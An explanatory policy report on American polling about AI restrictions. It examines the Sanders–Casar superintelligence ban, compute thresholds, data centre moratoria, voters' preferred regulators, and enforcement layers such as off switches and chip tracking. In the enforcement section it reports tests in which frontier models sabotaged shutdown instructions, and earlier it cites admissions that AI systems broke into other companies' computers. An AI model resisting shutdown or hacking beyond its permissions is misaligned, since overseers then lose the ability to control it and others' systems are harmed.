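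A month later, Stanford University ran a forum for 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Participants received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Earlier research found that such forums can make people more optimistic about AI, but that wouldn't necessarily reduce support for rules, since many people who like AI want more regulation. Neither event was about a pause on frontier AI or a ban on superintelligence, so the public has had the least discussion of this kind about the restrictions that most need explaining.

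### Human-like descriptions of AI

Journalists and researchers often write that an AI system "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics worry that describing AI in human terms (anthropomorphism) misleads the public about what it can do. If they are right, some of the support for restricting AI might come from the way people talk about it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this question on 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems. Within each topic, a random half read a version with human-like wording and the rest read the same material without it. For example, one text about language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think", where the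 plainer version had "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers measured the effect as a difference between two changes:

(after − before, human-like wording) − (after − before, plain wording).

They then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the two topics, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including views on losing control of AI and on its impact on society, and was inconclusive on the other.

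A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their opinions did change. They became more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37). Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, although the group was small.

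So a single encounter with human-like wording probably doesn't make people more afraid of AI, but an argument about its dangers can. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of years of exposure to such language, and its paid online volunteers don't represent the country. It also included no question about restricting AI, and someone can become gloomier about AI's impact without wanting the government to stop it.

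### How much voters need to know

There is a good argument that voters don't need technical knowledge to hold a sound opinion about AI's risks, just as airline passengers can insist on safety tests without understanding aerodynamics. How much danger a society should accept, and for whose benefit, is a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. The AI Policy Institute takes this view when it describes its mission, saying that the public has "valid concerns" and that politicians should act on them. The Wisconsin results on AI's mistakes also fit this view, because most people understood the danger of a confident wrong answer even if they didn't know the jargon.

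The opposing argument is that choosing a restriction also means predicting its effects. For instance, whether to pause depends partly on whether China would overtake the United States. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 41% of women and 31% of men thought China was already ahead in AI, while 7% of women and 18% of men thought the United States was. The strongest publicly available models are American. Someone who mistakenly believes China is ahead might oppose a pause because they want the United States to catch up, or support one because they think it has no lead to lose.

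In the Wisconsin survey, 42% agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do. People who believe this have reason to punish misuse but little reason to ban a system because it might escape control. Second Raven warns that regulation will rest on unstable foundations if policymakers mistake confusion about concepts for settled values.

There is a stronger case for trusting voters on goals than on methods. "Companies should show that a system is safe before releasing it" is a goal that anyone can judge. Few voters could say how many training operations should trigger a test, and pollsters are right not to ask them. Support for a pause is harder to interpret, because a pause sounds like a goal but is a method. Whether it would make anyone safer depends on what it covers and what happens while it lasts.

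But better-informed people don't seem to want fewer restrictions. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the people who scored highest on questions about AI's capabilities were the most cautious about superhuman AI. In the Maryland survey, 93% of people with postgraduate degrees supported testing before use, compared with 75% of those with a high-school education or less. These results are evidence against the idea that support for restricting AI comes mainly from ignorance of the technology, though neither a degree nor a good quiz score shows that someone understands a particular bill.

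## What the proposed restrictions would cover

In a poll question, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes down to a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 is longer and stranger than that. It contains three restrictions, each on a different set of systems:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence
- a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning an ability that could lead to superintelligence
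- a pause on "advanced AI", followed by a licensing system for the companies that build it

The ban on precursors has had the least publicity, but it could affect existing products the most.

### The pause and the licences

The sponsors define advanced AI as any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, as Stan explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Work on such systems would stop immediately and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. How long that took would depend partly on the president, who could prolong the freeze by leaving the department's posts empty or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

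After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, much as a national bank needs a federal charter to open. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing one to the public, Roll Call reported. These requirements are stricter than the safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, which required precautions but did not mention permission, and closer to the federal power to block risky systems that 80% of adults supported in Verasight's poll.

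In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means dissolving them. They compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason. People act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and take it anyway, so an engineer who hoped that a model would stay within the law, but had test results suggesting otherwise, could face prosecution.

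The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might therefore be able to keep a model by training a forbidden ability out of it. The United States would also seek agreements with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Lawmakers in the United Kingdom have their own bill to ban it, as Perrigo (2026) notes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

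### Whether existing models would count as superintelligence

Sanders, Casar and the journalists covering them described the banned technology in several ways during September, and the ban would cover different products depending on the description.

| Description | Level the AI must reach | How widely | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, early September | Matches or exceeds people | A broad range of domains or tasks | None |
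| Sponsors' press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Not stated | None |
| Sanders on X, early September | Smarter than any human | Not stated | Can operate beyond human control |
| Common Dreams, September | Surpasses human cognition | Not stated | Can resist being shut down |
| Bill text, 23 September (Stan) | Beats people | Most domains or tasks | None |

Sanders's office issued the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders's own description.

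Under the summary's definition, the strongest models on sale in late 2026 would probably be illegal. They can match an average adult at programming, translation, mathematics, legal questions and many other tasks, which is surely a "broad range". The summary also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a company couldn't avoid the restriction by selling a slightly weaker version. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so Brockman came close to saying that Astra met the sponsors' definition.

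The text unveiled three weeks later is narrower because a model must now outperform people, not just equal them, but it doesn't specify which people. If the standard is an average adult, a court might well find that a frontier model does better at most cognitive tasks, depending on how the court counted them. Models do best on written problems with checkable answers and less well on work that takes months. If the standard is the best expert in each field, probably no model on sale would qualify. Sanders's description on X is narrower still, covering only a model that is smarter than everyone and beyond anyone's control.

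The bill's second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and does not depend on comparing test scores. The early summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. Undermining a government takes much less than overthrowing one, and a determined prosecutor could apply the definition to a system that ran an effective disinformation campaign.

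Even people who want AI regulated have objected to the ban's scope. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who called for an AI agency before the Senate in 2023. Within hours of the announcement, he wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country acting alone. Raising the standard from matching people to beating them would not address that objection.

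### The precursor characteristics

The bill's ban on precursors would catch many systems well before they reached superintelligence, so whether a model counts as superintelligence may not matter much. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of six characteristics, and companies couldn't use one internally. The first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

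Reason argues that this would outlaw AI in use today, and its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors. When they unveiled the bill, they said current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on their own list. Three weeks earlier, Sanders's office had cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had broken into other companies' computers.

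A defender of the bill could answer that the sponsors were writing for the press. A court might read "automate" as meaning the whole process of AI research, which would exclude a model that writes code for human researchers. But the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that AI's own contribution to research accounted for most of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, the rate without AI's contribution would have been at most 1.5 times the earlier one, so AI made progress at least a third faster (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33). Lawyers could dispute whether that is enough to count as "greatly".

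The hacking characteristic is harder to dismiss, and one characteristic is enough for the ban to apply. Under the wording Reason quotes, the bill would probably ban at least some of the leading models on sale in late 2026. This is consistent with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI, because many systems are less capable. But the likely ban weakens the argument that people would lose little under a pause because their existing chatbots would keep running.

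The list also differs from the option most respondents chose in the AI Policy Institute's survey, which was to require guardrails against AI helping to create bioweapons. A company can comply with such a rule by training its model to refuse requests about bioweapons and checking that the refusals hold. A ban on the *capacity* to help is stricter, because training a model to refuse does not remove its ability to help make a virus more dangerous, and users sometimes find ways around refusals.

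Supporters of the bill would say that it is this strict on purpose, since a ban that applied only after someone had built a superintelligence would come too late. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill on the grounds that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). A software engineer at Google DeepMind also endorsed it, but said he was not speaking for his employer.

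The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and Casar may bring back only part of it. In November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. He thought it might attract Republican support. Such a bill would need to define "recursive self-improvement", a phrase the September text uses once without defining.

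### What the Data for Progress poll measured

Data for Progress published its poll on 9 September, six days after the sponsors announced the plan and two weeks before they unveiled the bill. Common Dreams paraphrases the question as whether voters would support a proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs. The paraphrase contains no compute threshold, list of characteristics or prison term. The 68% who said yes and the 25% who said no were responding to a one-sentence description of the plan.

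That sentence combined two policies. Marcus, who was open to a pause but opposed a permanent ban, would have had to reject both or accept both. So the 68% doesn't show how many people support each policy. The remaining 7% took neither side, a small share for a plan less than a week old. In the Future of Life Institute's February survey, 24% were unsure about prohibiting superintelligence, even though that prohibition would have ended once scientists and the public were satisfied. Data for Progress may have made it less convenient to answer "not sure."

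Support was nearly even across the parties, with 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans in favor. The nine-point gap is less than half the gap in the AP-NORC poll on whether AI is moving too fast. That suggests people were judging the policy and not Bernie Sanders, whom Republicans seldom agree with. The results came out one day after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, so most of the interviews must have preceded his resignation and the warnings that followed.

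The details of the actual bill could move opinion either way. Twenty-year sentences and the possible loss of current chatbots would presumably put some people off. Others might like the bill more if they learned that it would require approval before release, which is popular by itself. The poll is therefore weak evidence about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, though it is good evidence that a pause combined with a superintelligence ban sounds reasonable to most likely voters.

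### Drawing the line by training compute

The pause avoids most of the arguments about human ability because its threshold is a number. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go to predicting the token, and about four go to working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

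6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is nearly five times 10²⁵ and just under half of 10²⁶. Lawmakers have used both numbers as thresholds, so the same model can be subject to strict rules in one place but not in another.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶. A federal bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, uses the same threshold as the two state laws. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy.

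| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Main consequence above it | Example model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to test the model and reduce its risks | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | Pause, then charters and approval | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosure and incident reports | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosure and incident reports | No |
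| Hawley bill | 10²⁶ | Federal evaluation | No |

How strict a law is depends on what it requires of developers who cross its threshold, not only on how low the threshold is. The EU and the Sanders–Casar bill set the same threshold, but a European developer who crosses it has to do more safety work, while an American one would have to stop.

A model's advertised size can also be misleading, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the calculation. A model with two trillion parameters that used 200 billion at a time would take the same 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train as the example.

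A more serious problem is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2027, below the higher threshold, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029, below the lower one.

Companies can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute. Under Hawley's bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of advanced AI by rule, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation.

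Compute thresholds are still used despite these problems because the alternatives are harder to apply. A threshold makes more sense for deciding which models to examine than for measuring which are dangerous. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, however, crossing the threshold would by itself be enough to stop a project.

### Abilities, companies and uses

Lawmakers who distrust compute thresholds can name the dangerous abilities directly, as the precursor list does. The law would then cover a small model that is good at designing pathogens, but not a huge one that only forecasts the weather. Someone has to test for these abilities, however, and the tests may miss an ability that users then discover months after release. Developers also can't be sure before training whether the finished model will be covered. With prison as the penalty, a cautious company might give up on projects that would have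 been legal.

The AI Policy Institute's ban used a simpler test of ability. It covered any system more powerful than those of June 2026. The ban and the Sanders–Casar pause overlap, but each covers some models that the other doesn't. A new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under only the pause if it were no more powerful than the June 2026 systems, while a more powerful model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ would fall under only the ban. Voters who rejected the ban in June hadn't necessarily rejected the pause.

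Another approach is to regulate the company. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, goes much further. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). A company that met both conditions would be covered even if it trained a new model cheaply, but a small firm with a powerful model would be exempt.

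SB 27 would also restrict how AI companies use AI themselves, a subject the polls have barely covered. From April 2027, they could devote only a set percentage of their computing power to frontier research and development. For a period after last changing a model, they could sell it to customers but not use it to automate research on the next one. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, hope it will slow AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it too, but expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions and would not have endorsed such an aggressive bill a year earlier. For a voter who wants slower AI but not a halt, SB 27 may be a better match than standards or the Sanders–Casar pause. California legislators also have a bill for an outright moratorium, SB 11.

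Rules on particular uses of AI don't restrict its development. If a law requires testing of AI that makes important decisions about people, an employer who ranks job applicants with a chatbot has to comply, but someone who writes birthday poems with the same chatbot doesn't. These rules address worries that Americans raise unprompted, such as deepfakes, surveillance and unfair decisions. They do little about the danger that motivates the superintelligence ban, because a model could escape its developer's control during testing, before anyone had put it to a use the law covers.

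### Data centres

On 25 March, more than five months before announcing the superintelligence ban, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate, presenting it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would halt building and upgrading of data centres that develop or run AI "at scale" and exceed certain electricity loads, as Mollenkamp reported in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*.

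The sponsors presented the data center moratorium partly as a way to slow AI development. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause on training. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, cites the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had said they would favour slowing down if others did the same.

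But a moratorium on construction would not stop development, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. Suppose one of these holds 20,000 AI chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ a second, so training the example model above would take 4.8 million seconds, or about eight weeks. That one building could train six such models a year throughout the moratorium. If computing power ran short, its owner could also move chips from serving customers to training. Over several years, the moratorium would slow the growth of the largest projects, but it would also hold back hospitals and banks that wanted to run AI.

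Companies could also build in other countries. To prevent this, the bill would have the Commerce Department bar exports of chips and similar hardware to countries without comparable rules. Few countries have such rules, so this clause might restrict AI development more than the building freeze would.

To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass three kinds of law. One would have the government review AI products before release. Another would protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. The third would prevent data centres from raising electricity bills or damaging the environment, let communities refuse them, end their subsidies and require union jobs. Even if Congress solved every safety problem in frontier AI, new data centres could not be built until it also agreed on union labour rules.

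Polls suggest that voters also see data centres as a separate issue. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March, while views of AI in general stayed about the same. If dislike of AI were driving the opposition, both should have risen.

According to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, people named environmental concerns more than three times as often as negative views of AI itself. The main concern was water use for 18%, energy consumption for another 18%, and broader environmental effects for 14%, while 14% named negative views of AI.

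In March, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed a pledge at the White House to build their own energy infrastructure so that households wouldn't pay for it. Ocasio-Cortez said the pledge wasn't working, citing people's bills. If the pledge did work, some opponents of data centres would have what they wanted, and AI development could go faster. A pause on frontier models would slow development but disappoint these opponents, because nearby data centres could keep drawing power to run existing models.

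## Who voters want to set and apply the rules

Voters agree much less about who should write the detailed rules for AI and decide when a company has broken them than about whether AI needs restricting. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to pick one regulator, 28% picked the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

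The industry's four-point lead over Congress could easily be due to chance. It also arose partly because the list split supporters of government among three options but gave supporters of the industry only one. Together, the three government options got 61%. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute offered just two options, and 62% chose safety standards led by the federal government, while 24% chose standards led by companies. The overall split between government and industry was nearly the same in both polls, even though the industry was the top single choice in the first.

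Polls that use other question formats get different results. In October 2026, Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and independent experts outside government and industry came first. In May 2026, Fox News asked about each body separately, and more than half of voters wanted the tech industry to have "a great deal of responsibility" (Balara, 2026, *Fox News Poll*).

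| Poll | Format | Tech companies | Federal government | States | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Pick one | 28% | 35% (Congress 24%, president 11%) | 26% | not offered |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Rate each separately | 54% | 51% | 39% | not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Pick one of two | 24% | 62% | not offered | not offered |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Pick three | 21% | 33% (a new agency) | not reported | 48% |

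The 54% for the tech industry is the exception, probably because voters can hold companies responsible without wanting them in charge. A carmaker, for example, is responsible for its brakes even though the government sets the safety standard. Companies get more support when voters can give them a role alongside the government than when they would replace it.

### Companies as their own regulators

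About a quarter of voters favor self-regulation alone. The true share may be lower, since only 21% of Navigator's respondents included AI companies among their three choices.

The AI Policy Institute's wording may have hurt the companies a little, because it described company-led standards as ones where the companies themselves would evaluate whether they were complying. But the question also included the industry's best argument, that companies understand the technology best. Government-led standards won among Democrats by 67% to 23% and among Republicans by 61% to 25%.

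Voters are also suspicious of rules that companies propose. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 43% said the industry's proposed regulations were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third didn't know enough to judge. This suspicion is common in both parties. Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025) reports that 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Demand Progress campaigns against the industry on this issue, but *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also describes distrust of Big Tech across party lines.

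Some people distrust AI companies without trusting the government's judgement. In the Verasight survey, 80% would let the federal government block a risky system, but only 49% said it should generally have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety. Another 16% said the company should, and 35% weren't sure. So at least 31% of the sample supported the power to block without saying that the government should usually win a dispute. The first question concerned a system already found to be risky, whereas in a real dispute the two sides would be arguing about whether the system is risky.

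Wanting caution doesn't always go with wanting government control. In the December Fox News poll, women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and older voters to favour slower development, but they leaned towards letting the industry monitor its own creations. Men and voters over 65 leaned towards Congress.

### A bipartisan agency or a new department

Among federal regulators, voters in these polls most favor one that neither party would control. In September 2026, 74% of 2,200 registered voters supported creating a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to the Harvard CAPS/Harris results in HarrisX's *Our Partnerships*. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support for a federal AI agency two months earlier.

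The word "bipartisan" probably increased support for the agency. In the same Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 58% said there should be more AI regulation, so at least 16% of voters wanted the agency without saying they wanted more regulation. Some may have liked the idea of the parties working together, whatever the agency did.

A bipartisan agency would also be hard to keep bipartisan. Congress has traditionally kept agencies bipartisan by giving each one several commissioners, limiting how many could come from one party, and stopping the president from firing commissioners without a good reason. The Supreme Court has since ruled that the president may fire agency commissioners at will, except at the Federal Reserve. The July Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll (2026) found that 52% of voters favoured this ruling and 65% favoured the exception. Unless the courts extended the exception to an AI agency, a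 president could remove any commissioner who resisted pressure to approve or block a model.

The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill would be further from what these voters supported, because its head would answer to the president, and only 11% chose the president as regulator in the first Fox News poll. Only 33% of Navigator's respondents picked a new federal agency "similar to the Food and Drug Administration". The comparison may make that result harder to interpret, since the Food and Drug Administration is part of a cabinet department and the president appoints its head.

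Independent experts, the top choice in Navigator's poll, have no legal power of their own. Someone has to appoint them, pay them and act on their findings. The policy closest to this preference is probably independent review before release, backed by a public body that can enforce the result. Congress could also build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office that tests advanced models. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that a future administration could abolish the office, then asked about establishing it in law, which 64% supported and 17% opposed.

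### The seven-country experiment

Polls that ask only about the regulator can't show how much that choice matters compared with the rest of a proposal. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people from online panels in seven countries each compared nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Every proposal had three features:

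- its purpose, which was either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation
- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international

One pair of proposals might compare national safety rules made by a government with international innovation rules made by technology firms. A single choice doesn't show which feature mattered, because someone might pick the first proposal for any of its features. But over many thousands of random pairs, the proposals from governments and those from firms have the same mix of other features. If people choose the government proposals more often, it must be because of who makes the rules.

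A proposal's purpose mattered most. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They chose government proposals only about three points more often than firms' proposals, and international proposals about three points more often than national ones.

These gaps understate people's preferences somewhat. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same type of regulator, so the regulator couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57%, the gap was about

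3 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 5 points,

which means that roughly 53% chose the government and 47% chose the firms. That is far closer than the AI Policy Institute's 62% to 24%. The institute surveyed only Americans, and its government option included checking whether companies complied. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals specified only who would develop the rules.

The preference for government also grew as people answered more questions. It was four points stronger in the second area they considered than in the first, and about three points stronger in the third. Because the average was three points, the preference in the first area must have been below one point. Many people seem to have had no view on who should regulate AI until they had worked through some examples. Respondents also picked the proposal shown first 56% of the time, so position influenced their choices more than the regulator did. Randomisation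 stops this from distorting the averages, but it is another sign that opinions about the regulator are weak.

The answers also depended on what the AI was for. People preferred government rules for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for workplace AI, perhaps because they see it as a matter for employers. The preference for international rules was modest for the workplace and policing, and stronger for warfare, where one country's weapons threaten others. Separate arrangements for different uses would therefore fit these preferences better than a single regulator for every use of AI.

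Countries differed too.

| Country | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

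The two countries leading in AI were the only ones without a preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there are protecting a competitive advantage. Americans were also divided in the May Fox News poll, where 51% wanted to coordinate regulation with other countries and 49% wanted to act alone. About six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about the same share of Republicans wanted to act alone.

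Americans seem more willing to support particular international agreements on specific AI dangers than to have a global body regulate AI in general. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported and 26% opposed shared safety standards for advanced AI, even after reading that China might continue without restrictions. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% supported a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, with a United Nations agency to enforce it. But only 21% of Navigator's respondents listed an international organisation among their three most trusted regulators.

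### State laws and federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws has been unpopular with both politicians and voters. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill, and that 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban. When President Trump and Republicans in Congress tried again that autumn, Demand Progress found that 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose them. One question in that poll referred to "Republicans' policy", and that wording alone would put off many Democrats.

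The AI Policy Institute's question did not name a party. Only 16% of respondents said states should not be allowed to regulate AI. That share was 16% among Democrats and 20% among Republicans. Another 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, and 50% said states should be allowed to do so until Congress passes federal legislation. The remaining 14% weren't sure.

The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the 50% can also be added to the 16%, which makes 66% who chose an answer under which states would lose their authority either immediately or once Congress acted. Both totals are correct, because half of voters want state laws as a stopgap. Blocking state laws without replacing them is clearly unpopular. A federal law that set strong standards and then overrode the states might have majority support, but the question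 didn't specify how strong the federal law would be. A voter who wants state laws only until Congress acts may not want a weak federal law to cancel a strong one in California.

In the meantime, some voters want their own state to act first. GBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that 75% of Massachusetts voters supported a bill requiring major AI developers to create safety frameworks. The bill would also set up a state commission to consider issues such as hiring outside auditors to check that developers follow their safety protocols. A majority wanted Massachusetts to lead on safety standards instead of waiting for other states or Washington. Anthropic, which favours more regulation than many of its competitors, paid for the poll.

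Support averaged 56% for nine specific measures, including a requirement to report urgent safety problems within 24 hours and fines of up to $1 million per violation. That was well below the 75% support for the bill. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports AI safety laws, told GBH that no state bill at the time would let an official block an unsafe system. The 75% support is good evidence that Massachusetts voters would accept state oversight, but the commission they supported would be much weaker than a regulator that decides which models companies can release.

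### Wanting government action while distrusting both parties

Labow reports that most Americans want the government to do more about AI, but 39% trust neither party to handle it well, a larger share than trusts either one. This distrust may have little to do with AI. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), people in competitive states and districts estimated that federal politicians decide as most Americans would only 35% of the time. In November, HarrisX reported that 76% of voters thought corruption was high among officeholders in Washington. People who think this poorly of politicians would probably distrust both parties on most subjects.

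Voters who don't think highly of the government may still want politicians to act because they consider the government a better regulator than technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest that people decide separately whether AI needs rules and who should make them. Trust in government had no significant link to support for regulating AI, but people who trusted the government more had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. Even people who trusted technology companies slightly preferred the government.

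Voters may also distrust the government because they think it is doing too little. In the Demand Progress poll, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried that the government wouldn't regulate AI enough. A voter who answers "neither" could want a much stricter law because they think both parties are too close to the industry, or could be a libertarian who fears government control and wants no law at all. An independent agency might win over the first kind of voter, but the libertarian would probably see it as more bureaucracy.

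The parties may also have given voters little reason to prefer one over the other. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that in an Annenberg survey, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump. The two groups disagreed more about how she would have handled several other issues. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party convinces the public that it has the right approach.

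## How a restriction could be enforced, and what voters have been asked about it

No proposal in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey was more popular than a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Eighty-six per cent agreed with it and 6% disagreed. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 83% among Republicans, and 74% among voters under 35, the least worried age group. But the institute acknowledges that the question named no mechanism. Respondents couldn't know who would control the switch, when that person could use it, or exactly what it would shut down.

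In one sense the switch already exists, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can turn them off. But "guaranteed" suggests a stronger requirement, such as a model that cannot resist a shutdown or a government with the power to order one. The institute cites tests in which frontier models sabotaged instructions to shut down, and Congress has passed no law giving an agency the power to order a shutdown of frontier AI.

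The institute's report describes three layers of control that could serve as an off switch:

1. Upstream controls govern who gets the specialised chips that train and run AI. Governments can license sales, or require chips that prove cryptographically what they are or what they are running.
2. Midstream controls act on the finished model. Its developer can cut off users, disable particular abilities or correct the model in steps short of a full shutdown.
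3. Downstream controls cut off a data centre's power, network connection or physical access.

A limit on AI development depends mainly on keeping track of chips, because the authorities could stop a training run by cutting its power only if they knew where it was. Controls on finished models come too late to enforce a pause, which is meant to prevent models from being finished. They also fail once a developer has published a model's parameters, since anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy.

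### Finding large training runs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Google, design the leading chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them. If governments required sellers to record every buyer, and buyers to report resales, they would know roughly where anyone could train a large model. They could check these records against the building permits and large power connections that data centres need. Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, so cloud companies would also have to identify their customers and report very large orders, much as banks report large cash deposits.

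How well this works depends on the size of the training run. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 100 days it performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

Dividing the size of a training run by this number gives the chips it needs.

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Electricity | Rental cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $500 million |
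| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $50 million |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | $5 million |

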